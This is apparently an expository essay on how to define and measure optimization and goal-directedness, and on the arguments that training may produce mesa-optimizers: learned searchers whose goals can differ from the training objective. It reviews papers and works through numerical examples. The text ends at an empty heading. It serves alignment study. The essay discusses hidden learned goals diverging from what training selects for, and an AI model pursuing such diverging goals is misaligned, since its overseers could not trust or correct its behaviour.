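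In *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel looked for a measure that also reflects how much better one outcome is than another. They started with utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is. Their zero point and unit are arbitrary, so a good measure shouldn't depend on them. One attempt measured every utility from the worst outcome, but it failed because adding a terrible outcome with zero probability could push the score arbitrarily low. Wentworth's approach depends on the unit, since doubling all the utilities doubles the number of bits.

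Their follow-up, *Optimisation Measures: Desiderata, Impossibility, Proposals* (2023), sets out six formal conditions. The measure should:

- change continuously with its inputs
- stay the same if all utilities are multiplied by a positive number
- stay the same if a constant is added to all utilities
- be zero if expected utility is unchanged
- rise whenever expected utility rises
- give a random mixture of two actions the weighted average of their scores

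They prove that a measure meets all six conditions only if it is expected utility with some choice of zero and unit. They had hoped for a measure as informative as Shannon's measure of information, and they regard the result as moderately strong evidence against finding one under these conditions.

Scott Garrabrant suggested a measure that drops the last condition. It requires a way to measure how far an action disturbs the default probabilities, whether or not the change is useful. The amount of optimization is the smallest disturbance that would achieve an equally good expected result. If someone rearranges a whole kitchen to make a cup of tea, the unnecessary work doesn't count as optimization.

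MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel measure disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If a good outcome and a bad one are equally likely by default, and an action raises the chance of the good one to 90%, the action scores about 0.74 bits. In the form they give, an action that guarantees the good outcome scores infinity, even though that outcome already had a 50% chance by default.

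A commenter questioned whether optimization should rise with expected utility. Someone who wants to maximize income may earn more from a menial job than from robbing a person at gunpoint and getting away with it, but the robbery doesn't obviously take less optimization. The reply was that we may want to count only useful optimization, even if a less useful result is harder to achieve.

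## The view that goals should be read from behaviour and its causes

Some researchers hold that a system has goals to the extent that assuming it has them helps predict what it does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting the intentional stance. The observer treats the system as a rational agent and works out what such an agent would do, given its likely beliefs and desires. In the physical stance, the observer instead works from the laws of physics and what the system is made of. Both stances can apply to the same object, so the question is which one works better.

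Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of Dennett's examples. The first is a falling stone. Newton's laws explain why it follows a particular parabola, but supposing that it wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. The third example is a game-playing computer, for which they use AlphaGo's policy network, the part that can propose good moves without exploring what might follow. A mechanical description would be a huge list of weights, but it takes only a few words to say that the network wants to win at Go. The intentional stance therefore suits it very well, although its designers built no search into it. Under the 2019 definition, it would be an optimizer only if it had learned to search internally.

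### Comparing goals with mechanisms

Orseau and colleagues turn the two stances into rival statistical hypotheses. A device is a system that an observer describes directly, by a rule from inputs to outputs. An agent is a system that the observer describes by what it optimizes. Starting from equal odds, Bayes' rule gives:

probability of agent = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

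To calculate each term, the observer lists the possible devices and goals, gives each a starting weight, and averages how well they predict the behaviour.

Suppose an observer watches a robot make 20 moves on a grid. The observer considers four devices, each of which always goes in one direction (right, left, up or down), and gives each a weight of 1/4. The observer also considers 100 marked squares that the robot might be trying to reach by the shortest route, and gives each a weight of 1/100. Under every hypothesis, the robot makes the predicted move with probability 9/10 and each of the other three moves with probability 1/30.

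If the robot goes right 20 times and stops at a marked square, "always go right" and "reach that square" predict every move equally well, so the odds between them depend only on their starting weights. "Always go right", which describes the robot as a device, starts at 1/4, and "reach that square", which gives it a goal, starts at 1/100. The odds are therefore 25 to 1 that the robot is a device.

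Suppose a wall stands in the way, and the only shortest route round it is five moves right, three up, four right, three down and five right. The goal still predicts all 20 moves, but "always go right" gets the six vertical ones wrong. Each of those six is 27 times more likely under the goal (0.9 against 1/30), so together they are 27⁶, or about 387 million, times more likely. Dividing by the starting odds of 25 to 1 in favour of the device leaves odds of roughly 15 million to 1 in favour of an agent.

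The example depends heavily on the lists of rules and goals. A rule that turns when it meets a wall would predict part of the detour, so adding such rules would reduce the odds. The experiments in *Agents and Devices* used far more rules and only four goals. A triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. The devices chose a move based on the last move and whatever was in front of the triangle, which gives 24 situations and more than 10^14 deterministic rules.

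With these lists, a direct run to a balloon counted as an agent's behaviour by odds of about 900 to 1. A roundabout route of 66 moves to a balloon only 36 moves away also counted as an agent's, because it was still hard to explain by simple reactions. Running in circles and turning at every wall counted as a device's behaviour, and random movement was slightly more like a device's than an agent's. A run that headed for one balloon and then went to another counted as a device's when the agent hypothesis allowed only one goal, and as an agent's when it allowed the goal to change.

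In principle, one could include every computable rule instead of choosing the lists by hand, and halve a rule's weight for each extra bit of description length. But a planner is also a program, so any agent can be described as a device by writing down a planner followed by the agent's goal. The device description is then longer than the agent description by at most the fixed length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest using a speed prior, which penalizes the device description for the planner's running time. The agent description has no such penalty for planning, so nearly everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals, such as counting the length of a goal twice. That may be sensible, but the behaviour doesn't determine how large the penalty should be.

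They accept that the resulting probability is subjective and depends on the observer's background knowledge and computing power. Filan disliked this feature of definitions based on prediction.

### Asking what would change the behaviour

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) criticize the comparison of agents and devices for considering only what a system actually does. If a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe, an observer who sees only that the water has stopped might conclude that the rock is very good at pursuing the goal of stopping it. Kenton and colleagues add that when a system makes a single yes-or-no decision, the description of its behaviour is already so short that assuming a goal can't shorten it.

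They propose that an agent would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A company would set a different price if it knew its customers cared more about price. But the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but there is ice, so it may slip the other way. The cheese is in one of the two end squares. The model has three ordinary variables, and each has a "mechanism variable", which sets how that variable depends on the ones before it:

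- D is the direction the mouse chooses. Its mechanism is the mouse's decision rule.
- X is the square where the mouse ends up. Its mechanism is the probability p that the mouse goes the way it chose, initially 0.75.
- U is whether the mouse gets the cheese. Its mechanism is the probability q that the cheese is on the right, initially 0.9.

The mouse finds the cheese 70% of the time if it goes right (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and 30% of the time if it goes left, so it should go right.

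An experimenter can change X once by lifting the mouse into the left square during one run, which gives the mouse no chance to adapt. The experimenter can also change a mechanism by altering p or q in every run, and the mouse can learn about that change over many runs. If the experimenter lowers q to 0.1, going left finds the cheese 70% of the time, and the mouse's rule should switch to left. Lowering p to 0.25 instead has the same effect, because the mouse now usually slips. The experimenter varies one mechanism at a time, holds everything else fixed, and draws an arrow from that mechanism to whatever responds. Here, both p and q have arrows to the decision rule.

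Further interventions distinguish the mouse's goal from the means to it. If the experimenter makes the cheese arrive regardless of where the mouse is, the mouse has no reason to respond to p, so its position was only a means. The cheese has no later effects in this model, so the mouse's response to q can't be for the sake of anything further. If the mouse's choice no longer affects where it goes, the mouse stops responding to p and q, which indicates that it was adapting because of the consequences of its choice. The recovered graph runs from D to X to U, with D as a decision, X as an ordinary event and U as the mouse's utility.

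Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct graph under certain assumptions. One is that agents choose optimally after every intervention, which no real animal or network quite does. Another rules out some cases with several agents. For example, if a person and a robot have the same utility, the procedure wrongly treats them as one agent.

This approach handles Filan's counterexamples well. His liver would work the same way if digestion affected salaries differently, so it isn't pursuing a high bank balance. His Go player would choose other moves if the rules of Go changed, whether or not a master is standing behind him.

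Kenton and colleagues don't count a thermostat as an agent, because it doesn't adapt. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. Training would produce a different policy in a different environment, so the training process is an agent, but the finished policy generally isn't, because its parameters are frozen.

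Including training makes it harder to study learned optimizers, whose goals may differ from the goal that training selects for. If someone retrained the red-seeking agent in mazes with blue doors, the new agent would presumably go to blue doors. This would show what training rewards, but not whether the original agent, with its parameters frozen, is after red things or doors.

The verdict on frozen policies doesn't always hold, because a network with fixed parameters can still change how it reacts. A frozen network given a map as part of its input might take another route when the map shows a closed corridor. It would be adapting to a change in what its actions achieve, without any retraining. Testing a trained network this way, without the training process, seems closer to what people want to know about mesa-optimizers.

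### Scoring how well a goal predicts

Kenton and colleagues' *Discovering Agents* classifies a system as either an agent or not. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead score how goal-directed a system is. They also object that *Discovering Agents* never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. You can write essentially the same model of a mouse and its cheese with or without mechanism variables, but the procedure finds an agent only when they are included.

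Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, asks how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random:

goal-directedness = expected sum, over all decisions, of [log P(action taken, according to the best goal-based model) − log(1 / number of possible actions)]

The second term is the baseline. It is what an observer would score by treating every available action as equally likely.

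The first term requires a model of how a system with a given goal behaves. Assuming perfect behaviour would rule out clumsy agents, so the measure considers every level of competence. For each level, it uses the policy that achieves it with as much randomness as possible, to avoid assuming anything else about the system. When there is a single decision, the policy has this form:

P(action) is proportional to exp(β × expected utility of the action)

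The number β represents competence. At β = 0, all actions are equally likely. When β is large, the system almost always picks the best action, and when β is negative, it favours bad ones. The measure uses whichever β predicts the behaviour best.

Suppose a mouse sees some cheese and walks towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best-fitting model has β = log 2, which predicts exactly 80%. The average logarithm of the probability this model assigns to the mouse's action is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50, using natural logarithms. A random guess gives log(1/2), or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

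Unlike Wentworth's measure, this one doesn't depend on the unit of utility, because doubling every utility halves the best β. The score is zero for random behaviour and for any goal that the system can't affect. Oddly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues regard this as reasonable, because such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, and they note that a minus sign could be added to the score for systems that do worse than random.

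When nobody knows the goal, the measure is the highest score found across many utility functions. The researchers tested both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without entering the cliff squares along the top row, while wind sometimes blows it one square further up than intended. In the first experiment, they increased the share of random actions in the policies from 10% to 90%. The score for the environment's reward fell from 2.4 to nearly zero, and the score for the best goal they could find fell from 26.1 to about 0.1.

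In the second experiment, all the policies were optimal, but the goal region grew from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal region | Score for the true reward | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward mostly falls as the task becomes easier, although it rises slightly at the end. MacDermott and colleagues explain that when more policies do well, success is weaker evidence that a system is deliberately optimizing. The other score stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so it behaves as if its only goal were to reach those squares.

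That explanation is plausible, and it also means the score is weak evidence of which goal a system has. With four goal squares, the system was optimal for the full reward, but a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better. The search for goals is also imperfect, since with one goal square it found a score of only 34.3, although the true reward gave 37.8. The researchers warn that their method gives only a lower bound when a neural network represents the utility function, as it did here. The experiments were also very small, and the researchers expect that the calculation may be intractable in large environments.

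### The choice of goals and of a frame

Reading goals from behaviour seems too easy, because any behaviour fits some goal. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, which one could say is its goal. A rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The problem has a standard mathematical version in inverse reinforcement learning, where a reward function that gives zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour because it makes every action equally good.

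Each of the formal definitions deals with this. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* gives the zero reward a score of zero, because a system that is indifferent to everything should act at random, so assuming indifference predicts no better than the baseline. A goal such as "do exactly what this system does" is harder to dismiss, since it predicts every action. MacDermott and colleagues exclude it by measuring goals over states of the environment and not over the system's own actions. Orseau and colleagues can give complicated goals a low weight. Kenton and colleagues require the behaviour to change when its consequences do, which rules out both the rock and the broken thermostat.

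These answers exclude trivial goals, but someone still has to choose which goals to consider. If the triangle in the balloon experiments had been heading for an unmarked corner, none of the four goals would have described it well. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, the policy with 10% random actions scored 2.4 for one goal and 26.1 for another. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the goals can refer to its own actions, so the researchers consider it uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. Conversely, a system strongly directed at something nobody thought to measure may get a misleadingly low score.

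MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe the score as the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness, and they don't treat a low score as proof that a system has no goals. This is a fair reading, but it limits the measure's use for counting learned optimizers. Researchers can use it to identify some of these optimizers if they have a good guess about the optimizers' goals, but they can't easily use it to show that a network isn't one.

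A goal that predicts behaviour well in one setting may also predict it badly in another. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a single different action at the start leads them to different parts of the environment. The obvious remedy is to change the environment and measure again, as *Discovering Agents* does.

Abel and colleagues argue that the difficulty is more general. They start from an account in which an agent has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that an observer can judge whether a system meets each of these conditions only after making some further choice, and they call these choices together a reference frame.

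The boundary of a person using a stick could include the stick or not, and the boundary of a learning system could include a whole neural network or only its last few layers. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables a model contains. Kenton and colleagues had already accepted this about their own procedure, which would label a mouse's position as its utility if the model left out the cheese. Whether a goal is meaningful depends on a rule for excluding trivial ones, and whether a system adapts depends on which changes count. A policy that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive in one sense, but it is also a fixed function from inputs to responses.

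Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition and proof to later work. Their examples support the claim that people have to choose a frame, but are less persuasive as evidence that all frames are equally good. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but two people who agree on one can measure a car's speed and get the same answer. Abel and colleagues also raise the possibility of choosing frames by how well they predict or explain, in the spirit of Dennett.

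Differences in frame help to explain some disagreements about trained networks. The same system is an agent when its boundary includes the training process, but not when the boundary includes only the frozen policy. A claim about how common learned optimizers are therefore needs to specify whether the boundary includes training, which goals are being considered, and what kinds of change the system should adapt to.

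### What behaviour implies about internals

Behaviour can sometimes prove something about what a system has learned. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that sufficiently general agents must have an internal model of the world. For such agents, this contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal model because the world is its own best model.

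Their theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states, where any state can lead to any other and the rules don't change. A world model is an estimate of its transition probabilities, which are the chances that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. The agent sees the full state and receives a goal as an input. Goals can be sequences of up to n steps, such as "reach the engineer, then raise the alarm", and can offer alternatives. The agent's chance of achieving any such goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. One can then work out every transition probability P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most:

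√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with an unknown probability. An experimenter sets the goal "either start by going left, and then have the door open at most 50 times in 100 presses, or start by going right, and then have it open more than 50 times". A competent agent will start in the direction that gives it the better chance of success. The experimenter repeats this with other thresholds. If the agent chooses "more than" for thresholds up to about 70 and "at most" for higher ones, the experimenter can infer that the door opens about 70% of the time, even though the agent never reports a probability.

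For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the formula gives an error of at most about 0.07 if the agent can handle goals of 101 steps. The bound falls to about 0.02 for 1,001 steps. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the bound at 101 steps is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so an imperfect agent may know very little about rare events. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is competent only at goals about the next state need not have learned any world model.

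The original theorem assumes that the agent never randomizes and that nothing in the environment is hidden. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions. An agent that randomizes must still learn about its environment, although the model recoverable from its choices is less accurate. Cifuentes also shows that the agent only needs to be competent at a much smaller set of goals.

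These are strong results, but the term "world model" can suggest more than they show. The theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains enough information to calculate the transition probabilities. It doesn't imply that the network stores them in one place, uses them to predict what will happen or searches through plans. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers apply the term to many kinds of model, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world.

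A lookup table shows the difference. Suppose someone calculates the best action for every combination of history and goal and stores the answers in a table. The table satisfies the theorem's conditions, which don't depend on the agent's architecture. An experimenter could query it about the door and recover the right probability. But the table only retrieves answers when it runs, and whoever filled it in did all the searching. A system can also search without a world model, as a routine that looks for a square root does.

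The theorem also applies only to agents that accept a wide range of goals. The red-seeking agent has one fixed tendency, so nobody can give it the either-or choices that the proof needs. For a more general agent, the theorem does show that the agent must have learned a good deal about how its environment works. A table that covered long goals would be too large for any real network, so a network that performs as well as the table must produce its answers more compactly. It could do this by searching over possible plans, but the theorem doesn't rule out a large collection of learned rules that encode the same information.

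## The case that training favours search because search is compact

A table of stored answers can match a planner's behaviour, but for a varied task the table would be enormous. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training may therefore favour networks that search, because a short search procedure can produce good behaviour in many situations. They support this with a small mathematical model of varied environments and an argument about description length.

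### Dividing the work between training and running

The model starts from the idea that good performance requires some minimum number of bits of optimization, which either training or the trained network can supply. Training has to find habits that work in every situation the network will meet, whereas a network that searches while it runs only has to find a good action for its current situation.

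In 2019, the best programs for chess, Go and shogi used a hand-written tree search guided by learned judgements. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network trained to play chess well without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like one itself. A network trained on tic-tac-toe would not need to, since a few simple rules are enough for perfect play.

Suppose an environment consists of N different instances, and each one requires a completely different policy. The model has three other quantities:

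- P is the total optimization power of training, in bits. It is assumed to be roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- x is the number of bits of optimization that the network does for itself in each instance.
- f(x) is the number of training bits it takes to produce a network that can do x bits of optimization.

After training has spent f(x) on the network's ability to search, it has P − f(x) bits left for tuning the network's fixed habits. It must divide these among N instances, but the network can apply all x bits of its own search to whichever instance it is in. Each instance therefore gets (P − f(x))/N + x bits in total. The model assumes that training settles on the value of x that makes this total largest:

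x* = argmax over x of [(P − f(x))/N + x], where f(x) can't exceed P

An extra bit of search adds one bit to the total. It also costs f′(x) training bits, where f′ is the slope of f, and so takes f′(x)/N bits of tuning away from each instance. If each further bit of search costs more than the last, it is worth adding search until the two effects balance:

f′(x*) = N

Giving each of N instances one more bit by tuning would take N training bits. Search is the better use of training bits as long as it needs fewer than N of them to add its next bit.

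The paper doesn't specify f, so this example uses f(x) = x² and P = 10,000. The slope of x² is 2x, so x* = N/2 until the budget runs out.

| Instances (N) | Best amount of search (x*) | Total bits per instance | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

Search makes almost no difference with two instances, but it raises the total by a quarter with 100. From 200 instances onwards, training uses its whole budget on search, and x stays at 100 because 100² is 10,000. The total then stays at 100 bits as instances are added, while the total for a network that relied on tuning alone would keep falling.

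Hubinger and colleagues note that the network's computing power also limits x. A brute-force search would have to try about 10^15 candidates to achieve 50 bits, so the compute needed to run the search could limit x long before the training budget does. If x were limited to 20 bits, the total for 100 instances would be 116. This is still better than 100, but most of the optimization would come from tuning.

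### What the diversity model assumes

The result depends on f staying the same as N grows. Suppose instead that a searcher becomes harder to build in proportion to the diversity of its environment, so that f(x) = Nx. The total is then (P − Nx)/N + x, which equals P/N for every x, so search gives no advantage however diverse the environment is.

The paper defends the assumption in a footnote, on the grounds that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same in any environment. A commenter on the essay version, *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, thought this was plainly false for any realistic optimizer. It might hold for AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, but practical searchers rely on knowledge of their domain. For example, finding the longest path through a network of one-way links is hard in general but easy if the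 network has no loops. A searcher that uses such structure needs the right shortcut built in, and different environments may call for different shortcuts.

The reply was that the argument only needs the difficulty of building a searcher to be relatively independent of the environment. Environments would then still differ more in how much optimization they require than in how hard it is to produce an optimizer for them. The commenter had the opposite intuition, and neither side had measurements.

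A compromise between these positions still favours search somewhat. If f(x) = √N × x², the best amount of search is √N/2, which still rises with diversity. But for 100 instances it is only 5 bits, and search raises the total from 100 bits to 102.5. The model therefore supports the claim that diversity favours search if the number of bits needed to build a searcher rises more slowly with diversity than the number needed to tune habits for every instance.

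The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that every instance needs a completely different policy. Another commenter pointed out that GPT-2, an early language model, did well on many tasks with the same policy of predicting text. Suppose a tenth of all tuning helps in every instance and the rest helps in only one. Each bit of tuning then gives each instance more than a tenth of a bit on average, so training should never use more than 10 bits to gain an extra bit of search. With f(x) = x², the best x stays below 5 however large N becomes. Most real tasks share some structure, so assuming completely different policies probably exaggerates how strongly diversity favours search.

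It is also unclear how to count instances. Hubinger and colleagues compare an environment that always has the same broad features but random details with one that has two very different categories of situation. Either could count as more diverse, depending on the level at which one divides them up. They suggest holding diversity fixed at every level except one.

P is hard to measure as well. One commenter asked how many times gradient descent halves the space it searches, and another proposed calculating the share of all parameter settings that score at least as well as the one training reached. On that measure, P need not be proportional to the number of training steps, because steps that don't improve the score add no bits. The paper calls its model a toy model with "many questionable simplifying assumptions".

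### Storing the turns or finding the path

The compression argument is that some tasks require a very complex policy, while training is generally biased towards simpler networks. A network that searches can be much simpler than the policy it carries out, because it stores a method for working out what to do instead of storing each decision. This argument doesn't depend on the environment being diverse.

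Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a program that receives a maze and must output a path through it. To put rough numbers on their example, suppose every junction offers two ways forward and the correct turns follow no pattern, so storing them takes one bit per junction. Suppose also that a general path-finding program takes 4,000 bits.

The path-finder takes 4,000 bits however many mazes it solves, while the list of turns takes one bit per junction. For a single maze, the list is therefore shorter at 1,000 junctions and longer above 4,000. If the mazes have 100 junctions each, the two programs are equally long at 40 mazes, and at 400 mazes the list takes 40,000 bits. The path-finder also solves mazes that were never in training, for which the list is useless.

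The same effect should be strongest in tasks that vary in their details but share high-level features. Chess has a vast number of positions, but a tree search guided by good judgement works in all of them. The effect should be weakest for a classifier trained on random noise, which has no shared structure that a shorter program could use.

The path-finder is so short partly because it receives the maze as an input. A searcher generally also needs a way to determine its options, what each would lead to, and how good the result would be. A commenter on Hubinger and colleagues' essay argued that search generalizes well only if the system can determine all three accurately. AlphaZero, the program that learned chess, Go and shogi, could simulate moves perfectly because it had the rules of each game. A robot in a kitchen has no such rules, and whatever it has learned about kitchens adds to the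 length of its description.

If that knowledge took 100,000 bits, a searcher with a 4,000-bit procedure would be shorter than a list of one-bit decisions only if the list had more than 104,000 entries. This doesn't necessarily favour habits, which may encode much of the same knowledge. The paper also argues that a searcher can be simpler if it can work out the important features of its environment as it goes. But the comparison has to include everything the search relies on, and the search procedure may be a small part of that.

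Description length also depends on the language used. On AXRP, Filan asked Hubinger in which language optimizers are simple, and suggested that the overall size of the weights or the number of layers might matter for neural networks. Hubinger said he didn't know, but guessed that it wouldn't be very hard to write a basic search into the weights of even a simple network, and that many layers would help because the network could generate possibilities and then refine them.

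A fixed difference between languages can be large enough to reverse the result. Like a circuit, a network that passes its input once through a series of layers can't loop, so it needs separate weights for each repetition of a search step. If one step takes 1,000 bits and the search needs 50 steps, writing them all out takes 50,000 bits. The path-finder would then be shorter than a list only for mazes with more than 50,000 junctions.

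Researchers still use the argument, sometimes with more confidence than its originators had. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on AI governance, lists compression, diversity and tasks that need planning as pressures that "render mesa-optimization likely in capable systems". It also claims that encoding a policy directly would take exponentially more parameters in varied environments. That is true of a table with an entry for every possible input, because each extra bit of input doubles the number of entries. It doesn't follow for a network that only has to do well on its training data. In the maze example, the list grows in proportion to the number of mazes.

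### Other conditions that could matter

Besides diversity and compression, the 2019 paper considers several features of the task and the training process. All its predictions about them are hypotheses.

| Condition | Expected effect on learned search | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow training tasks | Less likely | A small set of tuned habits may be enough |
| Tasks that involve predicting people | More likely | A network that models people's planning might reuse the same machinery to plan |
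| Reachability | Less likely if no series of small improvements leads to search | Gradient descent changes the network only in small steps |
| Model capacity | More likely with a wider range of possible computations | The network must be able to represent a search algorithm |
| Bias towards simplicity | More likely | Search can be a compressed form of a complex policy |
| Penalty on running time | Less likely | Training does more of the work in advance |
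| Memory between steps | More likely | The network has longer to finish a computation and can store partial results |
| Built-in search | Less likely | The network has less need to learn its own |
| An information bottleneck, such as a genome | More likely | A small specification has to produce a large system |

The prediction about running time led Hubinger and colleagues to conjecture that the smallest circuit for a task can't be a mesa-optimizer. The prediction about narrow tasks suggests building many specialized AI services, rather than one general system, as a precaution.

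Capacity has two opposing effects on whether a network learns to search. The network must be large and flexible enough to contain a search algorithm. Size alone isn't enough, because a lookup table can never be a mesa-optimizer, however large it is. The paper considers recurrent networks, which pass information from one step to the next, more likely to learn a search algorithm. But a network with little spare capacity is under more pressure to compress its policy, which favours search.

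The prediction about modelling people was controversial. One commenter tested the reasoning by replacing "optimization" with "photosynthesis", and noted that a system that can reason about photosynthesis can't necessarily photosynthesize, but allowed that optimization might be different because it is so general. Another participant distinguished a network that consults a model of people from one that itself becomes a human-like reasoner because this is a good way to predict what people produce. Only the second is clearly a mesa-optimizer. The participant found this second case most plausible for tasks such as writing fiction or judging criminal cases, but considered the argument speculative even there.

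Ordinary gradient descent has no bottleneck like the genome. The paper suggests that one could arise if a system learned to design network architectures for many problems, because it would need a single policy that worked for all of them.

### The premises behind the prediction

The claim that training will often produce searchers follows from these arguments only if training favours short descriptions, search is the shortest way to perform well, and gradient descent can reach it.

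It is an open question whether gradient descent prefers short descriptions in the sense the maze example requires. Hubinger and colleagues find it more plausible that a process looking for the shortest source code would select an optimizer, and say the case is less clear for realistic training methods.

Training that strongly favours short programs might still not favour search. Someone walking through a maze can reach the exit by keeping one hand on the right-hand wall, if all the walls connect to the outer boundary. This rule is shorter than a route planner and works in any number of such mazes, but it never compares routes. Training could favour the planner if it rewarded short paths, or if some mazes had walls that didn't connect to the outer boundary. The compression argument therefore gives more reason to expect general rules instead of memorized answers than to expect search instead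 of other general rules.

*Modeling Risks from Learned Optimization*, part of a project that maps disagreements about AI risk, gives another way to reject this premise. If future systems can learn from little enough data, they might consist of many algorithms, each highly tuned to its own domain. The project also lists the breadth of the training task as a point of dispute. GPT-3 was trained to predict the next word of varied text, which is a very general task, and it learned to do new tasks from a few examples in its input. This supports the idea that broad training produces flexible procedures, but the project describes it as uncertain whether GPT-3 is a mesa-optimizer.

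Training may have trouble reaching search because half a search algorithm may be useless. The diversity model doesn't capture this problem if f(x) = x², since the first bit of search then requires almost no machinery. Suppose instead that any search requires 2,500 bits of machinery to begin with, so that f(x) = 2,500 + x² for x > 0. With P = 10,000, search is then worth having only if there are more than 100 instances.

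At 120 instances, a network without search gets about 83 bits per instance. A network that has the search machinery but does only one bit of search gets about 63, and the best searcher gets 92.5 by doing 60 bits of search. A training process that moved through these stages in order would have to get worse before it got better. Gradient descent might avoid this drop in performance if parts of the machinery were useful for something else, such as predicting what will happen next. The paper leaves open how well training can escape such traps.

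These premises were hard to test in 2019. Hubinger and colleagues thought that producing a mesa-optimizer with existing systems would require an artificial setup, and they had no precise definition of "optimizer" to check the result against. They described their work as "still only speculative", and in their conclusion they raised the possibility that advanced systems would very rarely be mesa-optimizers.

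## The case for general-purpose search that accepts new goals

The compression argument applies to any kind of search, including a planner that can only look for red objects. In August 2022, Wentworth made the stronger argument that training will tend to produce search that can accept new goals. If he is right, a learned optimizer's goal may be an input to its search, and researchers who found that input could change the goal.

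### What goes in and what comes out

Wentworth defines general-purpose search by its inputs and outputs. It takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad class and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. It doesn't have to handle every possible problem.

The definition deliberately leaves out how the search works. Many readers had pictured a process that generates complete plans and throws out the bad ones, and they doubted that training would favour anything so slow. People rarely plan this way. Someone who needs groceries may look for a free hour first, because time is scarce, and then pick whichever shop is nearest to where they will be. Choosing the hour rules out a huge number of plans they never have to consider.

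Efficient search also breaks problems into smaller ones. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, a planner can find a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento and another from Sacramento to Seattle. The same procedure can find both if it accepts different start and end points, but a procedure with Seattle built in as its destination couldn't plan the trip to Sacramento. Even a system with a single final goal therefore has a use for search that accepts many goals.

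Searching a large space also takes heuristics, or rules of thumb about where to look. A rule that helps with driving won't help with moderating an online debate, so a general-purpose search needs a way to generate new heuristics for new problems. Wentworth argues that a system can do this by relaxing constraints. It ignores some of a problem's requirements, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses the solution as a guide. In a maze, ignoring the walls turns the shortest path to the exit into a straight line, whose length is easy to calculate.

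A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, can use this estimate. It keeps extending whichever partial route has the lowest total of distance covered and estimated distance remaining. Suppose one route has covered 10 squares and stops 12 squares from the exit in a straight line, while another has covered 8 and stops 20 away. Their totals are 22 and 28, so A* extends the first. The estimate is never too high, because walls can only make a path longer. This guarantees that A* will find a shortest path if there is one.

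Straight-line distance works as a heuristic for any start and exit in a maze. Wentworth thinks good heuristics typically depend much more on the environment than on the goal. Limits on time, money and speed apply to many goals, so a busy person planning either a meeting or a holiday should look for a free slot first. A system could learn one set of heuristics for its environment and reuse it for many goals. It could also store the answers to recurring subproblems.

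### Why training might converge on it

Wentworth expects training to favour compact policies because a policy that needs fewer parameters leaves more of them free to vary. More settings of the network then produce that policy, so training is more likely to find one. Like Hubinger and colleagues, he thinks varied problems favour a few general parts over many specialized ones. Because search can call itself on subproblems, he expects training to favour a search procedure that takes its goal as an input over one with a fixed goal.

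Suppose a system has to handle 50 kinds of subgoal, and a planner for any one of them takes 4,000 bits. Fifty separate planners would take 200,000 bits. A single planner with a goal input might take 4,500 bits, plus 100 bits to specify each subgoal, for a total of 9,500.

The saving depends on reusing the planner. *Searching for Search* (2022), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, points out that this is difficult for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Because they can't loop while making a prediction, they need a separate learned copy of a subroutine for each use, unless their layers share weights. Forty copies of the 4,500-bit planner would take 180,000 bits, which would remove most of the saving.

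### The dispute over the word "search"

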